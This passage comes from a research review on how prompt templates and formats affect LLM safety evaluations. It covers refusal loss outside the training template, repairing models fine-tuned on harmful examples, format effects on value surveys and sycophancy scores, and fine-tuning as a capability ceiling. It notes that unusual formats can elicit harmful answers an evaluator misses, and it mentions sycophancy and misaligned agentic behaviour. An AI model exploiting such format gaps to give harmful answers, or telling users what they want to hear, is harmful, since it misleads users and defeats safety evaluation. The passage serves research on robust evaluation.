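There is less evidence on misaligned behaviour other than answering harmful requests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) cites research by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training with human feedback didn't prevent misaligned behaviour once a model moved from chat to agentic work. That move changes the task, the tools and the length of the interaction as well as the format, so the result is weak evidence about templates.

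### Repairing a model in the wrong template

A company may fine-tune a model on someone else's data and later find that the data also taught the model to answer harmful requests. The company wants the model to refuse these requests again without losing the new skill, but it doesn't know which template the harmful examples used. Guo and colleagues simulated this by training models on a useful task together with 1,500 harmful examples.

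In one case, Gemma-2-9B was trained in its native template to write database queries and to answer harmful requests. Guo and colleagues then repaired the model in either that template or a minimal one, and tested it in the same template they had used for the repair.

| Repair method | Native template: correct queries | Native template: harmful answers | Minimal template: correct queries | Minimal template: harmful answers |
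|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 63.3% | | |
| Return some weights towards the original | 67.6% | 5.4% | 7.9% | 41.7% |
| Add a "safety vector" to the weights | 68.6% | 5.6% | 7.9% | 45.7% |
| Guo and colleagues' method | 68.9% | 5.3% | 58.6% | 11.6% |

All three methods work when the repair uses the template in which the model learned the harmful behaviour. With the minimal template, the two older methods leave most of that behaviour in place. The model learned to write queries in its native template, so some of the drop to 7.9% on that skill may come from testing it in a different template rather than from the repair.

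Guo and colleagues' method gives the repaired model two teachers. On harmful requests it learns to match the token probabilities of the original, safe model. On ordinary tasks it learns to match the fine-tuned model, which has the skill. For each token, the loss is

loss = Σ q(v) log(q(v)/p(v)) + q̄ log(q̄/p̄)

Here q is the teacher's probability and p is the repaired model's. The sum runs over the teacher's most likely tokens v, and q̄ and p̄ are the total probabilities the two models give to all other tokens. The loss is zero when p and q agree.

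The original model's refusals depend on the template more than the method assumes, and the repaired models inherit this weakness. After Llama-2-7B had learned to give harmful answers in the minimal template, Guo and colleagues repaired it. When they repaired and tested it in that template, 20.1% of its answers were harmful, close to the original's 18.6%. When they repaired and tested it in its native template, the rate was 2.1%, close to the original's 1.7%. Copying the original model can restore its refusals, but there is no reason to expect it to make them less dependent on format.

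### Opinions or option numbers?

Value tests often use survey questions with numbered answers, which leaves them open to the same troubles as multiple-choice exams. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* used questions on which the majorities of two groups disagree, such as Democrats and Republicans. It measured

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ count the questions on which the model gives each group's majority answer. Training amplified whichever side was more common in the data. When 60% of the examples gave the Democratic answer, a version of Llama-3.1-8B had an agreement score of 0.72 with Democrats.

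This pattern broadly held under two rewordings of the question, but it weakened when letters replaced the option numbers. With letters, the range of agreement scores across training mixtures shrank by 0.04 to 0.19 for models trained with SFT alone, and by as much as 0.60 for models trained further. Reversing the order of the answers usually reversed the effect of the training data, as described in an earlier section.

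A little arithmetic shows how strong a habit of choosing certain numbers would have to be to cause that reversal. Take questions with two options and a model whose agreement is A in the usual order. Suppose it goes by the option's number on a share w of the questions and by the content on the rest. With the options reversed, its agreement becomes

(1 − w) × A + w × (1 − A)

If A is 0.9, this gives 0.74 when w is 0.2 and 0.26 when w is 0.8. The preference reverses only when w is above one half. This is a rough guide because some of the real questions have up to five options, but it suggests that the number often mattered more than the opinion next to it.

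The models behaved similarly on WinoGrande, a language test with two numbered options that has nothing to do with politics. The right answer is "1" for 51% of the questions, yet models trained on different opinion mixtures chose "1" between 13% and 95% of the time. A habit of choosing a particular number can't fully explain the results, though, because smaller models picked up some of the trained models' preferences by learning from their written solutions to arithmetic problems, which have no options. Those effects averaged a few points.

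Ordinary instruction-tuned models also express different opinions when the template changes. Three models without this opinion training answered the same survey in five templates. On average, the opinions they chose in the original template differed from those they chose in another template on 36% to 39% of the questions. For the template with the reversed order, the average was 47% to 51%. A survey in a single format is therefore a poor basis for describing a model's values.

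Gringras found large format effects in models much closer to the frontier, in tests of bias and of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Five models answered the same items as multiple-choice questions and as open questions. On the open questions, the share of non-sycophantic answers was 19.6 points higher and the bias test score 4.8 points higher, while the MMLU score was 9.2 points lower. The models' sycophancy ranking also changed, with GPT-5.2 the least sycophantic on multiple-choice questions and Claude Opus 4.6 the least sycophantic on open ones.

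These differences reflect changes in both the question and the scoring, because an extractor scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones. Gringras therefore attributes the gap to the measurement procedure and doesn't claim that the models became safer.

The format can also change without the evaluator noticing. In a larger experiment with 60,112 scored replies, Gringras ran six models through three scaffolds. One scaffold splits a question into parts, passes each part to a separate call of the model, and combines the results. This scaffold lowered the overall safety score by 7.3 points, but it usually dropped the answer options when it split the question. On sycophancy, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The other two scaffolds changed the overall safety score by less than a point.

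### Can fine-tuning put an upper bound on ability?

Evaluators who want to know the most a model could do often fine-tune it on the task, so that a bad prompt doesn't hide an ability. They reason that if the model already has the ability, a little training should bring it out in whatever format they picked, and the score should be close to the model's maximum.

In early 2024, researchers tested this reasoning by having GPT-3.5 Turbo play chess, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. The model received the moves of a game so far and had to give the next one. Some prompts listed the moves in one block of standard chess notation, while others split the same moves into alternating user and assistant messages, as if the two were playing each other. The researchers counted illegal moves and used a chess engine to measure how much each legal move worsened the position.

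Before fine-tuning, the rate of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to 25% across prompts that reliably produced a move in valid notation, and even small changes to the system message affected it. The researchers then fine-tuned the model separately in each format on its own best moves. The differences largely disappeared among prompts with the game in one block, and the resulting models often chose the same moves. The models fine-tuned on alternating messages still made clearly more illegal moves. Their legal moves also tended to be worse, but that difference was less clear.

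Fine-tuning therefore removed the effect of wording but left much of the effect of layout. A related model that OpenAI had tuned to continue text instead of chatting did better than all of them without further fine-tuning, making illegal moves in about 0.1% to 0.25% of positions. An evaluator who tested only the chat model with alternating messages would have greatly underestimated the best achievable performance.

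Critics of the experiment reasonably objected that the fine-tuning may have been too short and that OpenAI's service probably trains only a small set of added weights. GPT-3.5 had also probably seen a great deal of chess in standard notation, so the gap between familiar and unfamiliar layouts may be unusually large for this task. These objections limit how far one can generalise from chess. But a fine-tuned model's score still can't be treated as a ceiling on its ability, because an evaluator working on a dangerous task can make the same mistakes and won't have a better-performing related model to reveal them.

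A score after fine-tuning shows that the model can do at least that well. Treating it as an upper bound requires evidence that the model wouldn't do much better in other formats, such as similar results across several very different ones. For a dangerous capability, the formats tested should include those in which the relevant material normally appears, since the model has had the most training on them.

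### Does format sensitivity imply fragile alignment?

If a model's test scores change with the template, that might suggest its safety training is shallow too. One argument for this is that post-training optimises responses only in the template it uses, so refusal should weaken outside that template, as it did in all seven comparisons above.

The other argument is that safety depends more on bad cases than on averages. Suppose 2% of the formats people might use would get a harmful answer to a certain request. An evaluator who tries ten random formats will miss all of those formats 82% of the time, and one who tries a hundred will still miss them all 13% of the time. Such a failure would barely change a capability benchmark score, but a person who wants the harmful answer needs only one format that works.

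Much of the measured sensitivity to format, however, has little to do with how the model behaves. Some of it comes from scoring, as with the extractors discussed earlier, and this also affects refusal tests. Gringras found that replacing the language-model judge with a search for refusal keywords would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. The comparisons with and without a template also rely on automated judges, which can err more often in one format even when they apply the same rules to both, for instance if a model without its template continues the user's message instead of answering it.

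Many formats are also unnatural. Users of a company's chatbot can't remove the chat template, so plain-text results matter less there than results with different system prompts, long conversations and tool outputs. Plain-text results matter a great deal for open models, whose users can remove the template.

Some shifts are too small to tell us much. In the repair experiment, the difference between 1.7% and 2.1% is about three requests out of 700. Even zero harmful answers to 400 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7%. Half a percentage point could still mean many harmful answers in a popular product, so a small shift is usually a reason to test more requests.

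The most direct check is whether models whose refusals vary more between formats also lose more refusals in further training. Budathoki and colleagues' figures allow a crude version of this check. In the table, "format gap" is how many percentage points higher the original model's harmful-answer rate is in plain text than in the chat template. "Training loss" is how many percentage points the rate in the chat template rises after distillation in that template.

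| Model | SORRY-Bench: format gap | SORRY-Bench: training loss | HarmBench: format gap | HarmBench: training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.9 | 35.3 | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.6 | 4.7 | 16.3 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.4 | 4.1 | 23.3 | 27.6 |

Models with larger format gaps lost more on HarmBench, but on SORRY-Bench, Gemma had by far the smallest gap and lost by far the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the Gemma result shows that a small format gap doesn't guarantee robust refusal. Format sensitivity on ordinary benchmarks is even weaker evidence because it is less direct. It is a reason to test refusal in other formats, but only those tests can show whether refusal holds.

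### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The existing comparisons mostly use finished chat models, whose safety training differs in many ways besides format. A cleaner experiment would control that training.

1. Make two copies of one base model and give both the same instruction data and the same refusal examples. One copy sees the refusals in a single chat template, and the other sees them spread over about ten formats.
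2. Test both copies in the template they share and in formats that neither has seen, chosen from those that real products and users send.
3. In each format, pair every harmful request with a harmless one of similar length and wording, and add some ordinary questions.
4. Save all the replies, score them with two different judges, and have people read a sample without knowing the format.
5. Fine-tune both copies on the same harmless data and repeat the tests.

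If harmful answers rise according to a judge but not according to the human readers, the cause is scoring. If the model also fails on ordinary questions in the new format, it has a general problem with that format. If it handles ordinary questions well but gives more harmful answers, the problem is specific to refusal. The comparison between the copies then shows whether a single training template caused it. With H for the rate of harmful answers and f for a new format, the quantity of interest is

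D = [H(one template, f) − H(one template, shared)] − [H(ten formats, f) − H(ten formats, shared)]

A positive D means that refusal learned in one template depends more on that template. With 400 requests and rates near 5%, the standard error is about 1.1 points for each rate and about 2.2 for D, so the test could detect only differences of 4 or 5 points or more. Using the same requests throughout would make the test somewhat more sensitive. The fifth step tests fragility directly by showing whether the copy with more varied refusals also keeps more of them after further training.

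### Would training on varied formats help?

Mixing templates made answers to ordinary tasks more stable in Sadrieh's experiments. Lyu and colleagues suggest varying the templates in safety training too, but they didn't test the idea, and their own results raise some doubt about how much it would add. In one experiment, they added 2,483 harmful requests with safe replies to the arithmetic data and trained each model with a single template. Refusals still carried over to another format. For the model trained in the plain chat template, harmful answers on DirectHarm4 fell from 11.0% to 0.3% in that template and from 20.5% to 3.5% with the Alpaca headings, which weren't used in its training.

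The refusal examples carried over less well to requests in an unfamiliar style. On 100 such requests, the model trained and tested with the safety prompt gave 12% harmful answers when its training included refusal examples and 38% when it didn't. The original model gave none. Leaving the safety prompt out of training and adding it in testing brought the rate to 4% or 5%, with or without the refusal examples. These figures come from single training runs, but they suggest that refusal examples need varied requests at least as much as varied templates.

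Budathoki and colleagues instead varied the format of harmless training data, with mixed results. Gemma's rate of harmful answers on SORRY-Bench rose from 19% when all the examples were plain text to 39% when half used the chat template, 44% when four fifths did and 51% when all did. Llama's rates on HarmBench for the same proportions were 30%, 23%, 25% and 40%, so the even mixture did best, although the researchers write in their summary that mixing never improved on plain text alone.

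Varying the format of training examples can strengthen or weaken refusal, depending on what the examples teach. Training on refusals in many formats should make refusal less dependent on any one format, whereas training on harmless tasks in many formats teaches the model to comply in all of them and may weaken refusal in formats that narrower training would not have affected. A developer who varies the templates in a fine-tuning set should vary those of the refusal examples in the same way, then test refusal in formats that appear in neither.
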